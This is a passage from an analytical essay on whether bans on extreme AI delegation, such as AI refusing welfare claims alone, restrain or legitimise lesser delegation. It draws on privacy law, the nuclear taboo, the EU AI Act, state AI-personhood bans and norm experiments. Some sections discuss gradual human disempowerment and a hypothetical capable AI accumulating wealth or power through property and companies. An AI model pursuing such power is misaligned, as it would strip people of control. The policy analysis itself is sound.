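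A ban can also create groups with an interest in extending it. The agency's staff have careers in enforcement, and firms that have paid to comply will want their competitors to face the same costs. The ban also sets a precedent. Once a country has forbidden AI to refuse welfare claims on its own, a campaigner who wants the same rule for asylum claims only has to argue that the two are alike.

The more useful a ban would be as a precedent for further bans, the harder it may be to pass, because opponents can anticipate what would follow. Volokh gives the example of gun owners who oppose registration because they fear it will lead to confiscation. Similarly, a vendor that could accept a ban on automated refusals might fight it to avoid a later ban on AI recommendations.

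### What campaigners for AI bans claim

Few groups that campaign for bright lines on AI argue that these will make people resist lawful delegation. The AI Now Institute comes closest in *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale*, which says these rules "send a clear message" that the public determines whether, where and how anyone uses AI. That message would apply to every use of AI, including those no rule forbids. The institute gives no evidence that people would understand it this way.

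Some of its eleven rules go well beyond the extreme cases. One says that AI cannot be used to deny health insurance claims, which on a plain reading would also stop an insurer's staff from relying on an AI recommendation to refuse a claim. Others rule out using AI to replace public school teachers or for any military purpose. These rules are much closer to "no gas" than a ban on solely automated decisions is, and they would reduce delegation directly, whether or not anyone's attitudes changed.

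The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has a narrower aim. It asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. It doesn't endorse specific ones, but its examples include bans on delegating nuclear launch to AI and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

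The campaign describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and says they would prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue". HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) reports that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's lead organisers, argued that nations must at least agree on "what AI must never do". These arguments do not depend on people becoming warier of lawful AI.

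Some advocates expect red lines to increase the use of AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that binding limits would foster "the trust needed for AI adoption" and lay the groundwork for shared standards, monitoring and incident reporting. If both predictions came true, people would hand over more decisions to AI, under closer supervision.

Participants at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London that December, supported measures that went beyond banning the most extreme delegation to AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed session there with 76 experts from 16 countries and lists proposals that drew notable support but not full consensus. One would ensure that AI in critical infrastructure "can recommend actions but can never execute them without human intervention". This would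 rule out systems that act unless someone overrules them, as well as systems that act alone. Another would let people contest any AI-driven decision that materially affects their lives, even if an official had signed it.

The report also describes how red lines might spread. Participants wanted international meetings to produce templates that other countries could copy, and The Future Society expects AI incidents to reveal where governments need new lines. The order of events is a weakness in this plan, because participants widely agreed that work on lasting enforcement could begin only after governments had set the lines, and many warned that lines without technical verification could become purely symbolic. They doubted that anyone could verify whether a person was rubber-stamping a machine's decisions, and expected governments to cite national security and claim that superficial oversight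 was enough.

### Exact thresholds and the danger they miss

The main objection to bright lines is that the more exactly lawmakers define a threshold, the less closely it matches the danger they care about. This objection comes up in the interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 researchers who agreed, out of 182 invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

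The interviews were about AI that automates AI research. A "red line" meant a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, though not necessarily a ban. The researchers were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. The sample of 25 was small and largely self-selected, and ten came through personal contacts and referrals, so the interviews are more useful for understanding the researchers' arguments than for estimating how common each view is.

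One forecasting researcher objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A particular benchmark score is easy to check, but a system could reach it without being dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows exactly how to measure it. Others worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would not help. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) treats precision as a trade-off, because a more exact threshold is also easier to enforce.

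The same trade-off applies in the welfare office. The law can require an officer's signature, which is easy to check, or real judgment, which is hard to check. It could instead require officers to overrule at least 2% of the AI's recommendations. An inspector could easily check that, but officers could comply by overruling the 2% that matter least.

A former researcher at a leading AI company described red lines to Field and colleagues as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That trustworthiness suggests a reply to the objection. A regulator who weighs each case can be persuaded. The office's managers might tell her that errors are down, appeals are rare and housing claims are simple, and all of this could be true. If the law says that a person must decide, these arguments won't help the managers unless they can persuade parliament to change it. Schelling likewise accepts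 that the only limit both sides can agree on may cause them "unnecessary" nuisance.

This reply is persuasive, but it applies to a crude rule at any level of delegation. "No AI in refusals" is as hard to argue away as "no refusals by AI alone", and it would also stop an officer from confirming four hundred of the AI's refusals an hour. But the office would lose any help AI could give in catching wrongful refusals before they went out.

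## The case that banning the extreme legitimises everything below it

A welfare office that is banned from letting AI refuse claims by itself can still let it do almost everything else. According to the licensing view, the ban also makes the remaining delegation easier to defend. The best arguments for this view come from privacy law, social movements, nuclear history and the European Union's AI Act. All of them describe something that grew beneath a limit, but it is harder to show that the limit caused the growth.

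### Small intrusions and a moving threshold

In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan argue that American privacy law deals with large intrusions and ignores small ones, so the small ones accumulate. They call the large ones "chops", which expose people enough to create a significant and immediate risk of harm, and the small ones "nicks", which also expose people but with little immediate risk. They distinguish the two by how much cheaper a technology makes surveillance, how far it departs from current norms, how much power it gives the watchers and how many people it affects.

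Clearview AI is their main example of a chop. The company copied over three billion images from the internet, and police could suddenly identify almost any face. Canada's privacy commissioner called this illegal, and several large technology companies demanded that it stop. Amazon's checkout-free shopping, in which cameras and sensors track what each customer picks up, is an example of a nick. Customers who dislike this can pay at a kiosk instead, and the immediate risk to anyone is small.

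Nicks matter because the law measures intrusions against what people expect. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, American courts have asked whether someone violated a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and people who are used to cameras expect less of it. Hartzog and colleagues describe a cycle in which many nicks make the next chop seem unremarkable. That chop becomes the new baseline, and the nicks that follow go deeper. They think Americans would have rejected facial recognition if it had arrived together with security cameras. They also note that Google's smart glasses met a public backlash around 2013, but similar products from Apple and Meta drew more excitement than horror a decade later.

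People may stop noticing surveillance, or they may come to approve of it because it is common. In experiments, Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found that people's idea of what is normal combines how common something is with how good they think it is. This is some evidence for the second process, since seeing more of a practice could make it seem more acceptable.

*Two AI Truths and a Lie* (Hartzog, 2024) extends the cycle to AI. A company announces a tool that many people find creepy, such as emotion recognition in job interviews. Critics object, the company reassures them, and people feel uneasy when they first encounter the tool. Lawmakers might require an impact assessment. The company carries on until most people give in, then announces something more invasive. Hartzog concludes that unless lawmakers step in, the only limit on such tools will be what people can learn to tolerate.

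The welfare office could go through the same cycle. At first the AI fills in the reasons on refusal letters. Later it groups likely refusals so that officers can process them faster, and later still it alerts a supervisor to officers who often disagree with it. The AI never decides alone. If a claimant then complains that the officer's involvement was not meaningful, the judge may ask what competent offices normally do, and by then most of them may work this way. In Rizzo and Whitman's model, the law drifts because courts follow one another's precedents. Here it would drift even if every court applied the same test, because the test depends on normal practice, which would have changed.

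The article's criticism of procedural rules gives the licensing view its best support. Data-protection law mostly lets organisations process personal information if they follow the right steps, such as obtaining consent. Hartzog and colleagues cite a 1980 argument by the sociologist James Rule and others that such rules let organisations claim to protect privacy while demanding more data. A ban on AI deciding alone could work the same way. It looks like a prohibition, but an office could keep using AI by following a procedure, which is to have an officer sign each decision.

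But all these authors favour bans. Hartzog and colleagues want to prohibit the most dangerous surveillance because a prohibition holds even as people get used to being watched. Hartzog also endorses a list of proposed AI bans, including one on fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers, which is very close to the kind of ban at issue here. He thinks prohibitions are the best way to avoid "normative drift", though he would add duties of loyalty, design rules and protective defaults for the technology that remains legal.

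Hartzog and colleagues blame normalisation on a legal threshold that moves with public opinion. They say that nicks keep spreading when governments prohibit chops, but that shows only that the prohibition doesn't stop nicks. They also acknowledge that researchers don't know how widespread the shift towards approval is, or whether it exists at all, and that the ideal studies would follow people for years. Getting used to a technology isn't always a mistake. Hartzog notes that people once found caller ID and turn-by-turn directions creepy and now love them.

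### When a victory becomes a reason to stop

When campaigners win a ban, their opponents may cite it as proof that nothing more is needed. *Sticky Slopes* (Schraub, 2013) analyses cases like this, in which a movement's first success makes its next goal harder to reach. Its leading example is a lawsuit over same-sex marriage. In 2004 a Maryland court clerk refused Gitanjali Deane and Lisa Polyak a marriage licence because both were women (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*). The couple and others sued, and in 2007 the state's highest court ruled against them.

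American courts give extra protection to groups too politically weak to protect themselves. The Maryland judges pointed to the growing number of laws against discrimination based on sexual orientation and concluded that gay people were not that weak. The movement's earlier victories therefore counted against it. But a year later, California's supreme court cited similar laws in support of striking down the state's ban on same-sex marriage.

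The Maryland ruling depended on a doctrine that has little to do with AI. But Schraub describes other ways that a victory can block progress, and several would apply to a ban on delegation.

Campaigners often win their first vote with the mildest argument available, and that argument then frames their later demands. A campaign against automated refusals might say that nobody should lose their income without a person looking at the case, which few politicians would want to oppose. But when the same campaigners later complain about AI recommendations, the benefits office can reply that a person looked at every case. They would have done better to argue from the start that a person must work out whether the applicant qualifies, though they might then have lost the first vote.

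A victory can also reduce the political will for further action. In 2009 some environmental groups opposed a bill to cap American greenhouse-gas emissions, partly because they feared that if the president signed "landmark" legislation, the public would think the problem solved and voters would be hard to mobilise for the stronger measures still needed. A parliament that has spent a year on automated refusals may likewise feel it has dealt with AI in the benefits system.

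Politicians who supported the first measure can cite that support to defend themselves when they oppose the second. Schraub draws on research into people who hold racial prejudices but disapprove of them. They look for neutral reasons to refuse help, and having backed an anti-discrimination law gives them evidence that they aren't bigots. A minister who voted for the ban on automated refusals could similarly reject a limit on AI recommendations without seeming indifferent to claimants.

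It is hard to tell how often any of this changes the outcome. Schraub warns that people use some sticky-slope arguments as pretexts because their real reasons would be less acceptable. The minister may cite the ban in a speech against further limits that she would have opposed anyway because of the cost. To count this as a licensing effect, we would need reason to think that she would have voted differently without the ban.

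The effect of a victory also varies. Schraub cites a study of the American movement against the death penalty, which found no straight-line relationship between the movement's political successes and support for its organisations. A win can attract supporters who like to back winners, or lose supporters who think the job is done. The courts in Maryland and California drew opposite conclusions from much the same kind of progress. In Maryland, earlier progress did not block further progress for long, since the legislature legalised same-sex marriage in 2012 and voters upheld the law that November.

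A five-year delay could matter more for delegation than for marriage law, which was no harder to change in 2012 than in 2007. A welfare office may lose most of its experienced officers in that time. But a sticky slope sets campaigners back only if parliament would otherwise have passed something stricter than the ban, not if the realistic alternative was no law at all.

### Stigma on one weapon as cover for others

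The taboo on using nuclear weapons is probably the most successful bright line in modern history, so any side effects it had are relevant here. Tannenwald defines it in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo in this sense is the belief that using them is wrong, not the fact that nobody has used them since 1945.

In Tannenwald's wider account, the nuclear taboo has three effects. The regulative effect limits what leaders can do. The constitutive effect shapes how they see themselves and their weapons, so that they come to think of nuclear weapons as a separate category that a civilised nation doesn't use. The permissive effect matters most for the licensing view. By focusing attention on nuclear weapons, the taboo can shield other weapons, including conventional ones, from scrutiny.

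The evidence for the first two effects is strong. In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that their use would be "accepted throughout the world" as soon as people could get hold of them. Tannenwald traces how the opposite happened through public opinion, diplomatic statements, UN resolutions and the private moral concerns of decision-makers. NATO reduced the role of nuclear weapons, and the US army and marines gave theirs up. She finds restraint even where deterrence did not operate, so fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, make the same case for chemical weapons.

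The permissive effect is plausible but harder to demonstrate. Tannenwald notes that conventional bombardment as a whole can be as destructive as nuclear weapons, and that governments built up conventional alternatives as they relied less on nuclear weapons. A government can therefore destroy a city with conventional weapons without breaking the nuclear taboo, and may get credit for restraint. In the welfare office, journalists might similarly look for cases where a machine refused a claim and overlook the system that chose which claimants to investigate.

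But governments bombed cities before there was a nuclear taboo to make conventional bombing seem acceptable. American aircraft burned much of Tokyo in March 1945, five months before Hiroshima. The rules on conventional bombing have also become stricter since then. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted while the nuclear taboo was growing stronger, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The taboo may still have diverted some attention from conventional weapons, but it didn't stop people from objecting to them.

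The nuclear powers did not act as though the taboo against using nuclear weapons helped legitimise what it still allowed. Tannenwald shows that the taboo owed much to a grassroots movement and to non-nuclear states, and that the United States long resisted it because it wanted to remain free to rely on nuclear weapons. By contrast, a company that campaigned for a narrow AI ban would be better evidence that bans can legitimise what they leave out.

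In Tannenwald's history, the taboo also had a restraining effect. It came to cover all nuclear weapons, including small battlefield weapons that some American officials had once considered usable. The stigma therefore spread from the worst cases to milder ones, but only within the category of nuclear weapons. A later section covers surveys of how firmly the public holds to the taboo.

How far a stigma spreads may therefore depend on how broadly people define what is wrong. Tannenwald describes a contest between the view that technology is neutral and everything depends on how people use it, and the view that any use of nuclear weapons is wrong. The second view prevailed, so the stigma covered every kind of nuclear strike. A ban on AI deciding alone is closer to the first view, because the same system becomes acceptable once an officer signs. If people came to see it as wrong for AI to judge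 claimants at all, the stigma could extend to AI recommendations too.

### A ban with exceptions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. One is live facial recognition by police in public places, which is part of what the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification. The Act makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Police normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority before using it.

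Some of the strongest critics of this ban wanted a complete one. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, said the EU had taken its first steps towards legalising live facial recognition across the bloc. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International objected that, by not adopting a full ban, the EU had missed the chance to prevent serious harm to human rights.

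Before the Act, a police force that wanted to use live facial recognition had to rely on general data-protection law and persuade a court that the processing was strictly necessary. Now it can cite a list of purposes that the EU has accepted. The ban also applies only to live recognition, so a force can avoid it by waiting and running recorded footage through similar software, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

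The Act doesn't legalise anything by itself. According to its recitals, it is not intended to provide the legal basis for police to process personal data, and a member state that wants to use the exceptions has to pass its own law. The critics' claim is therefore best read as a political prediction that national governments will legislate up to the limit because the EU has defined it.

Sweden gives this prediction some support. In 2025 its government circulated a proposal to let police use live facial recognition in the situations the Act exempts from its ban. A minister could present the measure as applying European rules, which is easier to justify than a wholly new police power. Still, the government might have wanted this power anyway, and without Article 5 it could have proposed broader purposes or weaker safeguards.

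Hungary is a worrying case but a poor example of licensing. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people suspected of petty offences, including attending a banned Pride march. These offences fall far outside the exceptions in Article 5. Civil-liberties groups argued that the Hungarian law broke the European one, so the ban gave opponents an argument but did not stop the law from passing.

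This case differs from a ban on all automated refusals because it has exceptions. The equivalent in the welfare office would be a statute that forbade AI to refuse claims on its own except where fraud was suspected. Managers who had hesitated to automate fraud cases could then cite the statute. Under a ban without exceptions, they would have to infer approval from the fact that parliament had not restricted AI recommendations.

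### Growth without a ban

Security cameras, doorbell cameras and smart glasses all became more acceptable in places that had never banned them. Police in South Wales and London have used live facial recognition for years without a specific statute governing it. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal found that the Welsh force had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force revised its policy and kept using the technology. The practice therefore came to seem legitimate in Britain without a European-style ban with exceptions.

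The main reply to all four arguments is that if people grow used to a technology without a ban, evidence that they grew used to it under one doesn't show that the ban contributed. The licensing view could still be right, but only if the ban sped up a change that was already happening.

If the delegation that a narrow ban still allows would have spread just as fast without the ban, the ban is a small gain that campaigners can try to extend. If the ban makes that delegation spread faster, campaigners might do better to reject the ban and hold out for a broader one, as the environmental groups did in 2009.

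One possible test is to compare San Francisco, Oakland, Portland and Somerville, which have all restricted facial recognition, with the many similar cities that have not. If banning the most alarming technology makes the rest more respectable, number-plate readers and police requests for doorbell footage should have spread faster in those four cities. But residents of cities that ban facial recognition were probably already more suspicious of surveillance, which could hide the effect by keeping the use of other tools low.

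## The case that competition decides, whatever is banned

A ban could change how people feel about AI without changing how much they delegate to it. If one insurer cuts its prices by letting AI process claims, its rivals have to do the same or lose customers, whatever their managers think of AI. On this view, a ban may well have restraining or licensing effects, but cost and competition far outweigh them.

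### Why limits give way

Kulveit and colleagues recommend compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets or taking part in markets, and social norms against overly autonomous AI. But they expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a limit usually means giving up something valuable. The more people give up, the more they can gain by evading the limit, and companies may delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law".

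Suppose the welfare office employs a hundred officers at $50,000 a year each, and they spend twenty minutes on each file. Letting AI decide alone would save the full $5 million a year. If the law requires only an officer's signature on each decision, the office can keep five officers, who spend one minute per file, and the ban costs it $250,000 a year. If the law requires ten minutes of human attention per file, the office needs fifty officers, and the rule costs it $2.5 million a year. The office therefore has ten times as much to gain from evading the ten-minute rule, or getting it repealed, as it does with the signature rule.

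The bans that last may therefore be the ones that change offices' work least. A ban on AI deciding alone could stay in force for decades and look like a success, even though it survived only because offices could comply with little effort.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that if some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have lost the most influence. They conclude that limits will work only with international coordination.

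Firms face this pressure more directly. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power and run it day and night. Employers also pay minimum wages, social security contributions and payroll taxes for people but not for software. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

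The argument from competition fits an insurer better than a welfare office, since no rival office can take away the welfare office's claimants. The pressure on a welfare office to use AI comes from the treasury, which a determined parliament can overrule. But governments may want AI officials even without competition, because AI officials they can control don't take bribes, build factions or refuse orders on principle.

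### A route that no ban on extremes touches

Suppose the insurer lets AI answer customers' emails, then process invoices, then plan staff rotas. Nobody would put any of this on a list of red lines. The insurer's competitors do the same to keep their prices down, and so do firms in other industries. Workers and voters could both lose bargaining power, even though nobody intends to weaken them.

Workers lose their leverage first, because a strike hurts an employer by stopping the work. If a thousand employees do all the work at an insurer, a strike shuts it down. Once AI does 90% of the work, most of the business keeps running during a strike, and managers have a good reason to automate the rest.

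Employers also stop paying to train people for jobs they expect AI to take over. That makes the change harder to reverse, even if AI can't yet do the job well.

Workers may get little warning from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. Workers might therefore see no reason to object while they still have the power to do so.

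Next, wages supply less of the state's tax revenue, and companies that run AI supply more. A finance minister then has less reason to educate workers and more reason to keep those companies in the country. Citizens can still vote the government out, but the government loses less by ignoring them between elections, and a company that pays a large share of all taxes can threaten to leave.

A ban on solely automated decisions would barely affect this sequence. It might apply if the insurer let AI refuse claims alone, but the insurer could comply by having an employee sign each refusal. The ban would not cover the emails, invoices and rotas.

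The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who lose their work will also lose their political influence. Pensioners can't strike, and many pay little income tax, but politicians court them because they vote. This suggests that people can keep political influence after they stop working. However, today's pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's work was needed.

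### Bans on AI persons, owners and directors

Several American states have tried to stop AI from becoming a legal person, a status that lets people and companies own property, sign contracts and go to court. These bans are a useful test of the competition argument because, like bans on the most extreme delegation, they forbid something dramatic and leave ordinary uses of AI alone.

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022 and four states that have enacted them. The table covers those four and five others with unenacted proposals.

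| State | What the text does or would do | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood to AI | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state code | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state code | Law since April 2026 |
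| Ohio | Forbids AI personhood, ownership of property and company office | No hearing listed between November 2025 and July 2026; lapses at the end of December unless passed |
| Missouri and Wisconsin | Forbid much the same as Ohio's bill | Not enacted |
| Oklahoma | Forbids AI personhood | Passed the House in March 2026; not enacted |
| Kentucky | Confirms that AI is not a person | Proposed in September 2026 |

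Concern about AI did not drive the first of these laws, in Idaho. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), its sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels with robot sex workers. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, while protecting the status of existing companies. Utah's law, *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024), also covers weather and astronomical objects. It defines personhood to include the rights and duties of companies as well as individuals, so the state can't give AI even the limited legal status of a company.

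North Dakota may not belong in the group. AI Frontiers counts its law as a ban, but Liebman points out that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law is also a definition, but according to FastDemocracy it explicitly excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in LegiList's *SB 837*, also defined "life", "natural person" and "human being".

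None of the four laws has a separate rule on owning property or holding company office. In Idaho and Utah, a ban on AI ownership follows from the ban on personhood, because something with no legal rights can't own a house. A ban on running a company doesn't follow so easily, and according to AI Frontiers, the laws don't settle whether non-persons can run one.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, and would void any such appointment. It would also bar AI from owning or controlling land, intellectual property, bank accounts or digital assets. Anything an AI system generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

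The votes mostly fit the prediction that limits pass easily when they require little change. Tennessee's House approved its bill by 93 to 2 and its Senate by 26 to 6. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports a vote of 94 to 2 in Oklahoma's House, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found almost no organised opposition to such bills anywhere. AI had no legal rights before these bills, so few companies had to change anything.

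Ohio's bill would cost companies more, because it also covers oversight and liability. The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* includes one opponent, TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies. TechNet's opposition is consistent with the competition argument, but the list doesn't show which parts of the bill it opposed.

Bans that require little sacrifice can also fail to pass. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no progress on the Oklahoma bill after April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a state reluctant to regulate after President Trump told states not to stifle AI, though the bill's sponsor hopes to revive some of his own ideas. Kentucky's new proposal comes from a Democrat. It would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure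 AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

### Whether AI needs to own anything

AI Frontiers warns that a highly capable AI might use property, contracts and companies to build up wealth or political power at everyone else's expense, a danger that an ownership ban could address. Copying makes this worse because one company could create huge numbers of digital "persons", each of which could vote if the law allowed it.

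This route is hypothetical for now. AI has no such rights under American law, so the bans mainly stop judges from recognising them in future. AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth even without legal status.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to own anything. Suppose a pension fund lets AI decide which companies to invest in and how to vote its shares, including in board elections. The money still belongs to the savers, and the trustees still sign the accounts, so a ban on AI ownership wouldn't prevent this.

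Companies offer another way around such a ban. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's law conflicts with the legal status of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI. The AI in such a company would have no rights, but the company could own property and sign contracts. Ohio's bill would forbid naming AI as a director, but a human director could still approve whatever the AI proposed, leaving the human with formal control but not real control.

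The more useful parts of Ohio's bill get less attention. They would require owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over AI whose recommendations could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failure to do so could count as negligence. The owner or user would generally be responsible for harm the system caused. These rules would cover the insurer's everyday use of AI and give every insurer in the state the same financial reason to check its system's work. But they would discourage only harmful mistakes, so the insurer could still replace nearly all its staff with a system that made very few.

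Banning AI systems from owning property might even remove a way of controlling them. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an advanced AI with property could be fined, which would give it a reason to obey the law. AI Frontiers considers this worth studying but doubts that anyone yet knows how legal incentives would affect an AI system's behaviour.

Some supporters of these bans say the threat has already arrived. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run AI systems for office, including one in Wyoming. That candidate ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. Tennessee's definition of "person" would not have excluded him, because he was human.

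In Albania, by contrast, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system named Diella in September 2025 as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised it would free government tenders from corruption. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person still held formal authority.

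How much real control people gave up to Diella depends on which tenders it assesses, who can change its instructions and how often officials reject its advice, and its title reveals little about any of these. If Albania had banned AI ministers, Rama could have installed the same software in the procurement agency and had an official sign the contracts. The title did at least make people argue about the system, which they might not have done over an ordinary software upgrade.

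### Where competition is weaker

A narrow law can have large effects if nobody profits by resisting it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) gives the example of the Dickey Amendment, a 1996 American law that barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The law did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. Congress had also cut the agency's budget by the amount it had been spending on such research, so officials were responding to more than the wording of the law.

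This looks like a strong restraining effect, and it contradicts the idea that narrow bans never matter. But a health agency that avoided gun research lost no customers by doing so, while an insurer that avoids lawful automation might lose customers to a rival that adopts it.

An ordinary law can remove much of the competitive disadvantage within a country. If every insurer has to spend ten minutes on each refusal, and someone checks that they do, none of them gains an advantage by complying less. Foreign competition matters for manufacturers and software companies, but hardly at all for courts and benefits offices. Most proposals to reserve decisions for people would apply to these public bodies, where the competition argument is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues' general statement suggests.

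A treaty could do the same for traded goods. Suppose two countries each supply half of a market and both limit AI in their factories. If one drops its limit, it takes 80% of the market, so the other has to follow. They end up with half each again, but with fewer people in charge. A treaty that both kept would prevent this, though they would forgo cheaper production, and each would need to know that the other was complying. Military rivalry would make cheating especially tempting.

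A treaty that bans only the most extreme delegation would remove the competitive disadvantage of avoiding it, but the two countries could still compete by automating everything else. This reply to the competition argument therefore supports broader limits, or measures that change the incentives for delegation the treaty allows. For example, Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues and using the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

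Even a stopgap might help if people used the time well. Kulveit and colleagues call limits potentially important intermediate steps, and they want stronger democratic processes, AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests, and research on measuring human influence. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, so nobody knows how much time such a plan would need.

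In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated how long safeguards might delay the loss of human control. Without safeguards, human institutions passed the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. With procedures for contesting AI decisions and guaranteed attention to high-impact problems, they took 25 to 35 years. These figures come from assumptions about how institutions lose their capacity, so they illustrate the stopgap argument but are very weak evidence about real delays. The simulated safeguards didn't include a ban on the most extreme delegation.

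Sahoo proposes requiring human deliberation on some important decisions because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never practise it. A ban designed this way would delay the loss of human control by keeping officers skilled enough to take decisions back from AI.

### Doubts about gradual disempowerment itself

If a gradual loss of control is unlikely, a ban has little to slow. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They expect many people's jobs to shift towards supervising and controlling AI.

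They also doubt that competition rewards recklessness, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. The self-driving car business offers some support, as Uber and General Motors' Cruise both left it after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo became the American leader. But a gradual loss of human influence might not produce an obvious victim or a lawsuit, as a car accident can, so an insurer that replaces its staff with AI could escape the losses that dangerous cars bring.

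Another objection is that people will own the AI and so keep control of the wealth it creates. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from Beren Millidge. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position, but owning the old sources of wealth didn't stop them from losing power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows how one group can lose power to another more clearly than it shows how humanity could lose power to machines.

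AI might also make ordinary people more influential. A claimant with a good AI adviser could challenge a refusal she would once have accepted, and a small union could analyse an employer's accounts as well as the employer can. It is unclear whether this outweighs the loss of bargaining power from automation, and the answer may differ between a welfare office and a labour market.

These doubts weaken the case for a ban as a defence against disempowerment, but there are other reasons for one, such as fairness to the person whose benefits are at stake. Limits on delegation may also still help to slow the spread of AI, if it is slow partly because organisations have to obey rules and answer for mistakes.

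## Do legal limits change how people judge conduct that stays legal?

If a country bans AI from refusing benefit claims by itself, an officer might still legally confirm each of the AI's refusals after nine seconds. The ban should make people less comfortable with this practice on the restraining view and more comfortable with it on the licensing view. Economists and psychologists have tested how laws affect people's sense of what is acceptable, but mostly for conduct the law forbids rather than conduct it still allows.

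### The jump at the limit

The best evidence comes from *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023), which reports experiments with about 7,000 people in the UK, the US and China. The experiments tested whether laws change social norms, meaning shared judgments of what is appropriate. This is hard to test because norms also shape laws. For example, selling alcohol to children is illegal partly because people disapprove of it.

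The experiments avoid this problem by using laws with a numerical limit. A British shop may sell alcohol to a customer aged 18 years and one month, but not to one aged 17 years and 11 months. The two customers are almost equally mature, so without a law people should judge the two sales almost identically. If people disapprove much more of the second sale, the law must have caused the difference.

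Participants read about five such limits, mixed with ten unrelated scenarios. Each person saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody could compare a legal sale with an illegal one. Participants rated the behaviour on a four-point scale, scored from +1 for very appropriate to −1 for very inappropriate, so each step is about 0.67. Most had a chance to win £30 by matching the most common answer, which rewarded them for reporting the norm and not just their own opinion.

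A 2021 version of the paper by Lane and colleagues breaks the results down by scenario. It included about 5,800 people and had no American sample. The table covers its main experiment, which had 1,248 people across three samples, one of British students and two of the general population.

| Scenario | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in average rating, across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
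| Age of consent | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Bringing undeclared cash into the country | €100 below the limit | €100 above the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
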